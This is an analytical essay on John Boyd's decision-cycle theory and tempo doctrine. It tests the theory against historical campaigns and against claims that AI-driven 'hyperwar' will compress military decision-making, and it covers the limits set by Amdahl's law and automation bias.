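# Speed, decision cycles and seizures of power: whether a military theory holds in politics

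## Boyd's decision cycle and the doctrine of tempo

A decision cycle is the time an actor takes to notice a change, make sense of it, choose a response and carry it out. The idea entered modern military thought mainly through John Boyd (1927–1997), a colonel in the United States Air Force. Boyd argued that a side with a quicker cycle can leave its opponent so far behind events that the opponent's organisation breaks down while most of its forces are intact. His best-known term, the "OODA loop", has spread from air combat to ground warfare, business and sport. Writers on "hyperwar" have since argued that artificial intelligence could remove people almost entirely from the cycle.

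If an army collapses when events move faster than it can make decisions, someone trying to seize power might beat courts, legislatures, officials and the public by moving faster than they can respond. Whether that follows depends first on what Boyd claimed about war, which was more complicated than "the faster side wins".

Boyd published almost nothing, so his ideas spread by word of mouth. Grant Hammond outlines his career in the introduction to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), an edition of Boyd's briefing slides. Boyd joined the Air Force in 1951, flew in Korea at the very end of the war and then spent six years at the Fighter Weapons School in Nevada. There he had a standing 40-dollar bet, which he never lost, that he could let any pilot start behind him and reverse the position within 40 seconds. Later, he and the mathematician Tom Christie developed a way to compare fighters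 by how they gain and lose energy (height and speed taken together), using computer time Boyd had diverted without permission. The Air Force nearly court-martialled him for this and then gave him two awards. After retiring in 1975, he spent some twelve years on a set of briefings that grew to 327 slides. The longest, "Patterns of Conflict", covers military history from Sun Tzu onwards. Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025) contains transcripts of recorded briefings, including a delivery of "Patterns of Conflict" to Marine officers at Quantico, Virginia, in 1989.

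### The Sabre and the MiG

One of Boyd's favourite cases was the Korean War contest between the American F-86 Sabre and the Soviet-built MiG-15. By the usual measures, the MiG was the better aeroplane. It climbed and accelerated better at every speed and height, it could sustain a tighter turn, and in parts of its range it could also snap into a tighter one. Yet the Americans shot down far more aircraft than they lost. Hammond repeats a ratio of ten to one.

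Boyd explained the result to the officers at Quantico by breaking the fight into steps. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave a wider view than the MiG's, so the American pilot tended to see more, and his training helped him interpret what he saw. The Sabre also had fully powered hydraulic controls, which let it switch from one turn to the opposite one faster than the MiG could. A Sabre pilot with a MiG on his tail would turn one way, let the MiG follow, and then reverse. After a few reversals, the MiG slid out in front of his guns. The MiG could win in a single long turn, but it lost when the fight involved many changes of direction, because its pilot was still responding to the last change when the next one came.

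Boyd saw the general point only in the mid-1970s, when the Air Force tested two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17. He made each team of analysts predict the better aircraft from its own simulation before anyone looked at the flight data. Some of the predictions failed, and the analysts could not say why. The two aircraft looked closely matched on the energy diagrams, but the YF-16 won easily. It won because it could switch from one manoeuvre to another faster, an ability Boyd named "fast transients".

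The fly-off is the better evidence, since the forecasts came before the flights. By Boyd's own account, the Americans in Korea also had a better view and better training, so we cannot tell from their victories how much quickness alone achieved. Both cases concern individual pilots, but Boyd drew from them a rule for war in general. He ended an early briefing on air combat with the line "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

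### Observe, orient, decide, act

The OODA loop is Boyd's model of the decision cycle, which has four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A person observes what is going on and orients himself by forming from it what Boyd called "images, views, and impressions" of the world. He then decides on a course of action and carries it out. The action changes the world, so he observes its results along with whatever else has happened, and the cycle repeats. Boyd thought that people of every century and nationality do this, and that organisations do too.

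The diagram Boyd drew in 1995 has orientation at its centre. He never drew the circle of four equal boxes by which most people know the model, as Osinga points out in the primer that opens the volume of transcripts. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, summarises orientation as a blend of cultural traditions, earlier experience, genetic heritage and new information with the mental work of taking ideas apart and recombining them. What a commander already believes affects where he looks, which options occur to him and how he acts, and the outcome then alters what he believes. In this scheme, a decision is a hypothesis about the world, and the action tests it.

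Orientation is therefore the step at which a fast actor can still go badly wrong. Someone who reacts within minutes but is surprised every time has not learned from events and is still acting on an old picture. Boyd's historical example was France in 1940. He told the officers that the trouble was less the fortifications of the Maginot Line than the mentality that went with them, which tied the French to old ideas and a slow rhythm while the Germans moved fast. A commentator in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, even argues that Boyd's real insight was the centrality of orientation and that the emphasis on speed is a popular misreading.

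Boyd often recommended speed explicitly, but he valued it for its effect on the opponent's orientation.

### Inside the opponent's loop

Operating inside an opponent's loop means changing the situation again before he has finished responding to the last change. Boyd described the immediate effect as a mismatch "between that which he observes and what's really going on out there". By the time the opponent has formed a picture of events, they have moved on, and the same happens with his next picture. Boyd asked one of the officers to imagine a superior who sets him a demanding task, adds another when the officer is halfway through and already about 80 per cent loaded, then adds a third and still expects all of them on time. In combat, Boyd added, the man's life is also at stake, and then he starts "coming unglued".

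"Patterns of Conflict" then describes a chain of effects, which Boyd scattered over many slides but summarized on one as "shatter cohesion, paralyze effort, and bring about adversary collapse". Mismatch confuses individuals, who pass their doubts to one another. The group begins to lose its cohesion, meaning the trust, communication and shared understanding that let separate units act as one force. An attacker can hasten this by striking the connections between units as well as the units themselves. Paralysis follows, in which the opponent still has troops and weapons but can no longer coordinate them. Osinga describes the pieces as acting "at random", no longer part of a larger system. In the last stage, collapse, the opponent loses the will to resist.

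Boyd had a second, more psychological list, which he repeated in several briefings: "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos". Price reads it as a scale from mildest to worst, in which each state slows recovery and makes the next more likely. This is Price's interpretation, since Boyd never labelled the list a sequence. The reading is useful to a commander who cannot cause panic but may still be able to cause doubt, because doubt alone slows the opponent's orientation.

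The chain from speed to collapse depends on threat and scale. In Osinga's reading, loss of time disorients an opponent only when combined with physical threat, varied and unexpected moves, and the cutting of his links to the outside. A force that moves fast without threatening anything gives nobody a reason to panic. On scale, Boyd wrote of observing, orienting, deciding and acting "more quickly" only when discussing tactics. For whole campaigns he wrote of getting inside the opponent's "mind-time-space" and creating mismatches, and for strategy, of dissolving moral fibre and overloading the opponent's system. Osinga concludes that a quicker loop explains success well in a small engagement but much less well at the level of a whole society, which has many layers and more ways to recover. Even where the method works, the opponent may not collapse. Boyd counted it as a success if the attack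 left isolated remnants for others to mop up, and critics dispute whether the final links of the chain follow at all.

### Tempo as doctrine

Tempo is speed of action relative to the opponent, kept up over a series of moves. Both parts of the definition matter.

At Quantico, an officer asked Boyd whether his theory meant that one had to act first. Boyd said no. He warned against simply driving everyone to go faster, and said, "I can be slow as long as I slow his down even more." His example was the guerrillas in Vietnam, who moved slowly but still had the higher tempo because the Americans were too disoriented to operate even at that pace. Like fast vehicles, deception and ambiguity raise relative tempo, but they do so by lengthening the opponent's decision cycle instead of shortening one's own. An enemy can also learn to read a steady speed, so Boyd wanted the rhythm to vary. Current American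 joint doctrine keeps some of this idea. According to a planning manual that Price cites, commanders may sometimes gain by operating at a reduced pace.

The second part, sustaining the tempo, is necessary because the damage accumulates. Osinga argues that a late or mistaken response makes the next one worse, so an attacker needs only an initial advantage, provided he then keeps the opponent from recovering. A single fast stroke followed by a long halt does not meet that condition.

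The Marine Corps was receptive to Boyd's ideas. After Vietnam the American services again prepared for a large war against the Warsaw Pact in Europe, where Soviet numbers made attrition, in which each side wears the other down by killing, look hopeless. Manoeuvre warfare offered an alternative because it attacks the enemy's ability to act together and leaves much of his force undestroyed. Hammond credits Boyd, General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly with the Corps' adoption of it, and says that for five years Boyd taught the subject to every Marine officer who took the basic course. The Corps set out its approach in a short manual, *Warfighting*. Captain John Schmitt, who wrote the first version, used Boyd's briefings as a primary reference, and Brown and Osinga count the 1997 edition, Marine Corps Doctrinal Publication 1 (MCDP 1), among the doctrines that Boyd's work informed.

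Price lists the features of war that the manual treats as permanent, among them uncertainty, friction, disorder and fluidity. A force therefore cannot wait for disorder to clear. It must act amid disorder more readily than the enemy does, which depends on organisation as much as on speed. Boyd's model was the German armoured warfare of 1940. Each level of such a force has its own cycle, short for a platoon and long for a division, because the higher headquarters has more to watch. If every platoon had to send its observations up and wait for orders, the whole force would move at the pace of its slowest headquarters. Junior leaders therefore make their own decisions quickly, within a slower and broader plan. Boyd added that superiors can safely grant this freedom only if everyone shares a common outlook, and he quoted the German general Günther Blumentritt on the years of identical training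 that had produced one. Without that outlook, fast units stop acting together, and the force loses the cohesion it meant to destroy in the enemy.

Much of this was dropped as the idea spread. The Joint Chiefs of Staff promised in 1996 that American forces would achieve "OODA-loop dominance" by going through the four steps much more quickly than any opponent. After Boyd's death, General Charles Krulak, then commandant of the Marine Corps, wrote a tribute praising him for teaching the services about "compressing time, using time as an ally". The short version spread furthest, and it is also the easiest to put into numbers.

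### A response that comes too late

Suppose an attacker changes the situation every 4 hours, and a defender needs 10 hours to get from observation to action. At hour 0 the attacker's tanks cross a river at a northern ford. The defender sees this and begins to move a reserve to the ford. At hour 4 the tanks turn south towards a railway junction. At hour 8 they leave the junction and cut the road to the defender's headquarters. At hour 10 the reserve reaches the ford ready to fight, but the tanks have gone, and the situation has changed twice since the defender observed it.

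The defender falls behind even though it started promptly. If it had first looked at the situation three hours after a change, its response would have come three changes late. The smallest possible lag is the defender's cycle divided by the attacker's interval, rounded down. Here, 10 hours divided by 4 gives a lag of two changes. Halving the cycle to 5 hours would still leave the defender at least one change behind. A response can arrive before the next change only if the cycle is shorter than 4 hours.

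On these figures, the lag stays at two or three changes as long as the defender drops each old problem and reassesses the situation. Boyd said that the opponent falls further and further behind, which could happen if the defender builds up a backlog or if confusion lengthens its cycle. If the defender must deal with every move in order, its first response comes 10 hours after the move it answers, its second 16 hours after and its third 22. If the cycle grows from 10 hours to 14, every response is at least three changes old.

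The example also shows why the attacker has to keep going. If the tanks make one more move at hour 12 and then stop for a day to refuel, the defender's first two responses still miss. But the third, which begins at hour 20 and takes effect at hour 30, meets the situation it was designed for.

This argument assumes that a response has value only while the situation it answers still exists. That is plainly true for the reserve at the ford and for a pilot trying to bring his guns to bear, but not for every response in war. Suppose the defender had used the same 10 hours to prepare to destroy the one bridge that carries all the attacker's fuel. Losing the bridge would have stopped the tanks however many times they had turned in the meantime. The defender would have lost ground while preparing, perhaps a good deal of it, but the attacker could have escaped the response only by winning outright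 before the bridge fell. Boyd's theory gives no general rule for telling which responses lose their value when the situation changes, and a court or legislature facing a seizure of power might have either kind available.

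## Whether outpacing an army makes it collapse

The defender at the river responded too late each time, but it kept responding. Boyd's theory also requires the slower side to lose its ability to coordinate, and then its will to fight. A footnote in the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, which the novelist and former infantry officer Tom Kratman quotes in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, attributes this collapse to an advantage that the consistently faster side gains and that grows with each cycle, until events overcome the other side.

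### Whether an army has a loop

Jim Storr, a British officer, argued that armies have no decision loop and that the idea of getting inside one was "deeply flawed". Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, quotes his argument to answer it. Storr estimated that a division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more, needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out. If it observed, planned and acted strictly in turn, its loop would last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War and other recent operations reacted far faster. Storr concluded that armies observe, orient themselves and act all the time and make decisions only occasionally.

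On Storr's figures, a division could produce a new plan every 12 hours, even though each plan takes 36 hours to work through. It can do this because its activities overlap. While its brigades carry out one operation, its staff plans the next and its reconnaissance units go on reporting. In the river example, the defender fell further and further behind when it dealt with each move in turn. An army that works on several problems at once need not build up that backlog, but it still needs hours to move a reserve to a ford, so it can still arrive too late. Storr's figures count against an advantage that grows by itself with each cycle, but they do not show that a faster opponent has no advantage.

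Boyd's defenders reply that Storr refuted a diagram Boyd never drew. Richards points out that in the sketch Boyd finally made, most actions flow directly from orientation, with no separate decision. A trained unit that recognises a threat acts on it without waiting for orders. Lieutenant Colonel Dave Lyle similarly notes in *Looped back in* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that Boyd's arrows run both ways between the steps, so one step does not have to end before the next begins. On this reading, Storr's description of a working army is close to Boyd's own. Richards adds that Boyd never claimed that going through any loop faster gives a decisive advantage, and Price quotes Osinga's warning against treating superior speed in command as the essence of the idea.

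Richards concedes, though, that for years Boyd informally described the loop in much the same simple way as the critics do. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Richards's website, Slightly East of New, describes Boyd as still doing so in 1989. The manual's footnote is a fair summary of what many officers heard.

The defence also makes the theory harder to test. *Speed versus Quickness*, by Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, describes two imagined adversaries. One spends months misleading the other about where he will attack. The other, who normally reacts faster, rushes to the wrong place and falls into confusion. Spinney says the slow planner had the "quicker" loop because he controlled the pace of events. Richards similarly writes that anyone who produces confusion, paralysis and collapse is operating inside the opponent's loop, however one draws it. If the side that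 keeps the initiative is quicker by definition, no battle could show the quicker side losing. A test has to measure speed separately from the result, or identify the better orientation before the fighting starts.

Kratman objects to applying reasoning about a pilot to an army. A pilot who loses a leg will almost certainly lose the fight, while a corps commander who loses one per cent of his force asks for replacements and carries on. An army has depth, so a local shock need not spread. It also responds more slowly than a pilot's hand, because a general's orders have to pass through frightened men, cautious subordinates and mud. This friction slows the attacker too, who has to keep up the pace despite resistance within his own organisation.

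### The evidence from history

Later research does not support the ten-to-one ratio from Korea. In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Stephen Robinson withdraws the figure, which he had repeated in his book attacking Boyd, *The Blind Strategist* (2021). He collects newer estimates that range from 8.2 MiGs for each Sabre down to 1.1. Two historians put the overall ratio at 5.8, but estimate that Sabres shot down only 1.4 MiGs for each loss against two elite Soviet divisions and about nine against everyone else. The MiG's cockpit and controls were much the same in both groups, so they cannot explain the gap. Differences in training and experience probably explain most of it. Some MiG losses had nothing to do with decisions in a dogfight. Some MiGs went into spins at very high speed without being hit, and Sabres ambushed others as they took off or landed.

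In the early 1980s, Boyd wrote in the margin of a critique that the loop came from the YF-16 and YF-17 tests, not from Korea. The lower ratio therefore weakens the theory's most popular illustration more than its original basis.

*The Blind Strategist* makes the broader charge that Boyd built manoeuvre warfare on the self-serving memoirs of German generals and on the British writer Basil Liddell Hart, who exaggerated his own influence on German tank warfare. It claims that Boyd then ignored evidence against these sources. Brown (2021), in *Opportunity Lost*, accepts part of this. He edited the Boyd transcripts with Osinga, so he is not a neutral reviewer, but he calls the historical chapters the book's strongest part. He also grants that "entirely valid questions" arise from a series of conferences in 1979 and 1980, at which two former German generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin,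 contradicted much of what Boyd's circle believed about German methods.

Brown rejects the accusation that Boyd knowingly misled people. Robinson examined a version of "Patterns of Conflict" from 1978, before those conferences, but the Marine Corps archives hold 33 versions of the slides, several of them later. On a recording from about 1986, Boyd calls Liddell Hart's best-known book "a lot of garbage", which suggests he did not accept Liddell Hart's work uncritically. This evidence is a better defence against the charge of dishonesty than against the charge of bad history. At Quantico in 1989, Boyd was still using the German armoured forces of 1940 as his model.

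James Hasik set out theoretical and practical problems with Boyd's work in *Beyond the Briefing* (2013). The most serious weakness in the evidence is the choice of cases. A writer who mostly picks battles that the faster side won cannot learn from them how often fast sides lose, or whether the winners would have won anyway. Even the Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, which calls the attack on Boyd in *The Blind Strategist* "facile and hyperbolic", acknowledges that he was not a professional historian.

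Kratman reviews the battles that Boyd's associate William Lind used to support the theory. At Leuctra in 371 BC, the Thebans beat Sparta with a column fifty ranks deep on one wing. They must have worked out that formation beforehand, and the last decision on the field was the order to march. Kratman attributes their victory to a better idea rather than to speed.

Richards opens his case with figures from the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Since 1900 the larger force has won only about 60 per cent of the time, and the technologically superior force about half. Other factors clearly matter too. Speed may be one of them, but so may training, planning and the skilled use of ground.

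### France, 1940

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked the Netherlands and Belgium, and the best French and British forces advanced north to meet the attack. Meanwhile, seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions were moving through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, further south. They crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel coast a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

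At Sedan, on the Meuse, events followed Boyd's chain closely. German aircraft bombed the French 55th Infantry Division, a reserve formation, for much of 13 May. In the evening a rumour spread that German tanks were already behind it, and gunners and infantry fled, although no German tank had yet crossed the river. The local corps had reserves for a counter-attack, but they did not attack until the next morning, when the first German tanks were arriving. French doctrine slowed the response because it taught a "methodical battle" in which higher headquarters controlled each stage. The supreme commander, Maurice Gamelin, also worked from a headquarters without a radio.

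Speed was not the only cause of the disaster. Gamelin had sent his main mobile reserve, the Seventh Army, to the far northern end of the line. When Winston Churchill asked him on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, he replied that there was none. A strong reserve behind Sedan might have given even a slow staff time to recover. The Germans had also concentrated far more tanks and aircraft at the crossing than the defenders had. The German high command grew nervous about the pace and ordered halts. One of these, outside Dunkirk, helped more than 300,000 Allied soldiers escape by sea.

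The French army did not lose its will all at once. In early June some sixty French divisions held a new line along the Somme and the Aisne against more than a hundred German ones, and many fought hard before the line broke. By then France had lost much of its best equipment and many of its best troops, so its losses and smaller numbers explain the defeat in June at least as well as disorientation does.

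Political decisions ended the campaign. Paul Reynaud, the prime minister, wanted to continue the war from abroad but resigned on 16 June. The next day his successor, Philippe Pétain, announced on the radio that the fighting must stop. Large numbers of French soldiers surrendered before any armistice was in force.

### Iraq, 1991

In a letter quoted in the encyclopedia article *John Boyd (military strategist)*, General Krulak wrote that the Iraqi army "collapsed morally and intellectually" in 1991, and called Boyd an architect of the victory. The ground campaign looked like a case of paralysis. An American-led coalition attacked on 24 February to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, sent its heaviest force around the open western flank, and stopped after 100 hours, having taken tens of thousands of prisoners.

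Boyd's share of the credit is doubtful. The US Army fought according to AirLand Battle, its 1980s doctrine, and Holm finds in *An Alternate Portrait of Ruin* that the doctrine did not adopt Boyd's conclusions. Kratman, who studied it at Army schools in 1984 and 1988, remembers hearing nothing about Boyd or the loop. But Boyd's theory could still be right about the battle even if he did not shape how the Army fought, so what happened to the Iraqis is more useful evidence.

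The Iraqi troops had been under air attack since 17 January 1991. Five weeks of bombing had destroyed vehicles and interrupted supplies, and many of the conscripts at the front were hungry or had deserted before the ground attack began. The four days of fast manoeuvre that followed therefore cannot explain the surrender on their own.

Iraq's better troops kept obeying orders. Iraqi units attacked the Saudi town of Khafji after nearly two weeks of bombing. During the ground war, Baghdad managed to order a withdrawal from Kuwait, and divisions of the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's best force, turned to block the flanking attack. One of them, the Tawakalna Division, reacted late, but it faced the right way and fought to hold its ground. The Americans destroyed most of it in little more than a day because they had better crews and firepower, including tanks that could find and hit targets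 at longer range, even in darkness and blowing sand.

The army in Kuwait broke within days, but the government in Baghdad survived. In March, rebels took control of much of southern Iraq and the Kurdish north. Saddam used surviving Guard units to crush them and ruled for another twelve years.

### Iraq, 2003

The second war began on 20 March 2003, and by 9 April American forces controlled the centre of Baghdad. Speed clearly helped. American columns bypassed cities on the way north, and armoured units raided the capital on 5 and 7 April, before the Iraqis had organised a coherent defence.

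But Saddam had done much of the damage to his own command. He feared a coup, so he kept commanders from coordinating, and officers learned not to report bad news. The American military's Iraqi Perspectives Project (2006), which drew on interviews with captured leaders and on Iraqi documents, describes a meeting on 2 April at which generals heard that the advance from the south was a feint and that the real attack would come from Jordan. American divisions were then closing on Baghdad from the south. This was a failure of orientation like those Boyd described, but fear inside the regime had caused much of it before the invasion. Many ordinary soldiers also went home.

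The Iraqi state fell in three weeks, and then a different opponent appeared. About 140 American service members had died by 1 May 2003, when President George W. Bush declared major combat over. More than 4,000 died in the eight years that followed. A quick victory need not lead to a long war, but the occupation helped to create its own enemies, above all by dissolving the Iraqi army in May, which left hundreds of thousands of men with military training and no pay.

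The faster American tempo had little effect on the insurgents. They worked in many small groups, which chose their own targets and could wait weeks between attacks. Losing contact with a headquarters would not have stopped them. As Price observes, an insurgent can keep the initiative at a slower pace by surviving longer than his opponent is willing to fight. Lyle, writing about American strategy in general, complained that much of the defence establishment had come to treat paralysis as the goal of war and to assume that a faster pace would break an enemy's will. He thought paralysis useful only as a temporary step towards a peace in which both societies could coexist.

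### Attacks on leaders

If a fast attacker wins by disabling the enemy's centre, a direct strike on that centre ought to have a similar effect. The political scientist Robert Pape examined such strikes in *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of when bombing makes governments give in. He thought they were unlikely to succeed, whether they aimed to kill the leader, provoke a coup or revolt, or cut the leader off from his army. Leaders are hard to find, and a successor may continue the war. People under bombardment have little reason to side with the bomber, and the regime's security forces are still there to stop them if they do. Armies have backup communications and can fight for some time on instructions they already have.

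In 1991 the coalition attacked Iraq's leadership and communications from the first night. Saddam survived, nobody overthrew him, and his orders still reached the troops in Kuwait. In 2004 Pape argued in *Foreign Affairs* that precision weapons had made air power far more effective in support of ground forces, but had not made attacks on leaders work. The 2003 invasion opened with an air strike that was meant to kill Saddam but missed, and dozens of later strikes on senior figures also failed.

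The strikes on Iraq's leaders nearly always missed, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to remove a leader than of what follows when an attacker succeeds. There is some evidence of what follows from Saddam's capture in December 2003, since the fighting grew much worse the next spring. Pape also asked whether governments gave in, which is harder to achieve than making them lose control of their forces for the few days that an invader with tanks at the border may need.

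### When paralysis has occurred

Paralysis has come closest to what the theory describes when the opponent had a single chain of command, its units needed orders from the centre, and the defeat left no time to recover. There are few such cases, and the winners usually had other advantages, so these conditions describe what has happened and are not a general law.

When an army has a single chain of command, a failure at the top or a decision to stop can reach everyone. In August 1945 the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria on three fronts and defeated a Japanese army of more than 700,000 men in 11 days. Boyd considered it one of the best-executed blitzkriegs. In a comment on Slightly East of New, Lieutenant Colonel Hiro Katsura of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force agrees that surprise paralysed Japanese decision-making, but lists other causes too. The best units had already left for the Pacific,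 and those that remained lacked training, fuel, ammunition and modern tanks. Many surrounded units still fought to the last. Japan's surrender stopped the rest, even though many officers continued to argue for resistance after their commander announced the order to disarm. Pétain's broadcast had a similar effect in France. In Iraq after 2003, nobody could have given such an order to all the insurgent groups.

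When units depend on orders from the centre, a delay at headquarters leaves them inactive. On D-Day, 6 June 1944, German generals needed Adolf Hitler's permission to send in important armoured reserves. Spinney credits Allied deception with keeping German tanks away from Normandy long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead. Larry Kummer, a blogger on military affairs who replied to him, sees little evidence that the deception affected German deployments much, and blames Hitler's "bizarre command structure" instead. Kummer, who admits he is unsure of the details, says Hitler heard the news at roughly noon and released the tanks that afternoon. Meanwhile, German units in the field reacted faster than the Allied units they faced, as Spinney himself says. Boyd's advice to let junior leaders act on their own within a shared plan therefore also protects an army against paralysis.

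A defeated army has no time to recover if it has neither reserves nor space to retreat into. France had no strategic reserve in May 1940, and German tanks needed only a week to get from the Meuse to the Channel. The Soviet Union had both reserves and space when Germany invaded in June 1941. The Germans surrounded whole armies and took some three million prisoners by the end of the year, and Soviet commanders were often as confused as the French had been. But the country could give up hundreds of miles while it raised new divisions, and in December the Red Army counter-attacked outside Moscow.

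## Hyperwar: what AI speeds up and what it cannot

In the campaigns from France to Iraq, people made the decisions on both sides, and the faster army gained hours or days on the slower one. Writers on hyperwar expect a far wider gap, because software can make some decisions in less time than a person needs to read about them.

The best-known version comes from John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition. Their 2017 article "On Hyperwar," in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, defined hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from Boyd's loop (quoted by the American Security Project), so that a cycle takes almost no time. Husain had a commercial interest in the forecast because his company sold AI software.

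### An older word

Husain and Allen, in *When machines will do the planning*, an extract from a later book, acknowledge that they did not invent the word "hyperwar". In the Second World War it referred to a global conflict fought in many theatres at once. John Warden, the Air Force colonel whose ideas shaped the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, used it in the early 1990s for a near-simultaneous attack on all of an enemy's most important points with accurate weapons and stealth aircraft. Warden's planners could choose every target beforehand. In Allen and Husain's hyperwar, people set broad aims while machines plan the missions, carry them out and adapt as events change.

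Part of the gain would come from a shorter cycle. A drone that needs no signal from a distant pilot can react at once and still works if the enemy jams the link. The rest would come from making more decisions. Headquarters staff tire and can weigh only so many choices in a day, but an army can copy software onto as many computers as it can afford. Husain and Allen describe the resulting supply of decisions as essentially infinite. A large group of sensors and weapons could then gather against one weak point, strike before the enemy reinforced it, disperse, and repeat this elsewhere.

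Attacks of this kind would work by saturation, which means making more moves at once than the other side has the capacity to answer, however fast it is. The tanks in the river example had speed without saturation. They made one move at a time, and the defender was late in answering each. A defender under saturation might answer any single move in time and still lose, because it has ten others to deal with.

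Husain was more cautious about reducing people's role than the definition suggests. In a 2017 interview with the news site Fifth Domain, he spoke of shrinking the loop "to nothingness", but he expected people to decide whether to start a war and commanders to continue supplying intent. He thought a person might have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. He warned that giving up too much human control too soon would compromise safety and that keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy, but he did not say where the right balance lay.

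Allen connected the idea to Boyd's chain of effects. In a 2021 talk, which the US National Defense University summarised in *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), he argued that rapid movement through the loop would force America's opponents to cut their own loop to zero, and that this would end in "moral collapse". Automation might well make an opponent react later than it otherwise would, but it adds no new reason to think that reacting late leads to collapse, which was already the weakest step in Boyd's theory.

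### Past the point of comprehension

*Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond* (Kallberg, 2018) goes further than Boyd, who wanted to get inside an opponent's loop, and proposes eliminating that loop. The paper is a short research note on cyberwar by Jan Kallberg, who worked at the US Military Academy. He imagined two sides attacking each other's networks at rising speed until one of them can no longer understand what is happening, a point he called the comprehension barrier. In his scenario, human deliberation fails first, followed by the responses that people authorised in advance or left to machine learning. He named the stage beyond the barrier the "Zero Domain", a battle in which only one side is really taking part.

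The slower side then has no working decision cycle. It cannot observe accurately, it has nothing to orient towards, and its actions do not affect events. Kallberg thought that an organisation with a strict command structure and a culture of fear might reach this state sooner than a less skilled but more agile opponent. He added that the slower side regains its decision cycle if the faster side cannot keep up its speed.

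Kallberg presented these as ideas under development and offered no example of them in practice. They are most plausible inside a computer network, where an attacker can change files, addresses and software while the defender's analysts are still reading the logs. Tanks and fuel depots cannot appear and vanish that quickly. Even in a network, a defender who understands nothing about the attack can sometimes disconnect the machines, which is crude and disruptive but does not require keeping up with the attacker. Kallberg only asserts that the Zero Domain makes land, sea and air unimportant, and a government with ruined networks still has soldiers who can hold a road.

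Some strategists in China's People's Liberation Army expected a related threshold, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) by Elsa Kania, an American analyst of China's armed forces. At this "singularity" on the battlefield, human thought can no longer keep pace with combat, and people have to hand much of the decision-making to machines. Kania was reporting what officers had written, not what China's forces plan or are able to do.

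Kallberg's barrier leaves the faster side with a clear view of the battle. The Chinese writers Kania discusses expected human minds to fall behind, which would include those of the winning side's commanders. A general in that position might have much faster weapons than the enemy but know little more than the enemy about what those weapons were doing.

### The steps that stay slow

In the river example, the defender needs 10 hours to get from observation to action. Suppose 6 of those hours go on moving the reserve to the ford, and the other 4 on noticing the attack, making sense of it and choosing a response. If AI cuts those 4 hours to zero, the cycle falls to 6 hours. The defender is then 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67, times as fast, and better software cannot raise that figure.

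Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines that share a calculation among several processors. If a fraction *p* of the total time can be made *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

Here *p* is 0.4. Software that works ten times as fast as the staff gives an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. Infinitely fast software would give 1.67, so the tenfold improvement delivers most of the possible gain.

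The attacker in the example changes the situation every 4 hours. With a 6-hour cycle, the defender's response comes at least one change late instead of at least two, but the reserve still reaches the wrong place. If the attacker also automates, the defender can lose even that gain. Suppose the attacker spends 3 of its 4 hours driving and 1 deciding. Instant decisions cut its interval to 3 hours, so it changes the situation twice in the defender's 6-hour cycle, and the response is again two changes late.

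The limit is much looser when a task consists mostly of handling information. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That makes this step at least 400 times faster. If a crew waits 25 minutes for a warning about a missile launcher and then takes 2 minutes to turn away, the total drops from 27 minutes to about 2, which is roughly 13 times as fast. For a bomber crew with a three-hour flight to its target, the same 25-minute reduction shortens the mission from 205 minutes to 180, which is 1.14 times as fast.

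The split between thinking and moving is less fixed than the arithmetic implies. A staff can start moving the reserve before it finishes the plan, and a good forecast might put the reserve near the right ford before the attack begins. Better software could therefore shorten the drive indirectly. But the defender then has to commit earlier and on less evidence, and the drive gets longer if the forecast is wrong.

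This limit applies only partly to saturation, because the formula describes how long one cycle takes and doesn't restrict how many can run in parallel. An army that can prepare a thousand attacks at once gains a great deal even if each bomber still flies for three hours. Other factors then limit it, such as the number of aircraft, bombs and targets worth hitting.

### Faster mistakes

Boyd thought that a fast actor with a wrong picture of events was still in trouble, and critics of military AI have built on this. In a 2022 article on automating the loop, Johnson draws on Boyd's concept of orientation to question whether machine learning can take over command decisions, which are made amid novelty and uncertainty and involve human perception, emotion and rules of thumb. The American military's own writers also treat skill as part of the advantage. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare,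 Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines the traditional advantage as going through the loop "more skillfully and rapidly" than an adversary.

Husain's account of current practice also leaves out orientation, the step Boyd put at the centre. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports his view that AI already plays a significant part in observation, tactical decisions and action. The omission may only reflect how a journalist condensed an interview, but it matches what the military has bought, which is mostly help with finding and ranking targets.

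A person assigned to check what the software proposes may still miss its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking hard enough at the evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 by having students monitor a simulated flight, some with gauges alone and some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag events, the students using it missed about four in ten of them, while those with only the gauges missed almost none.

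Students in a laboratory had little at stake, but trained crews have made similar errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles. The crews had learned to trust the system and had little time to decide.

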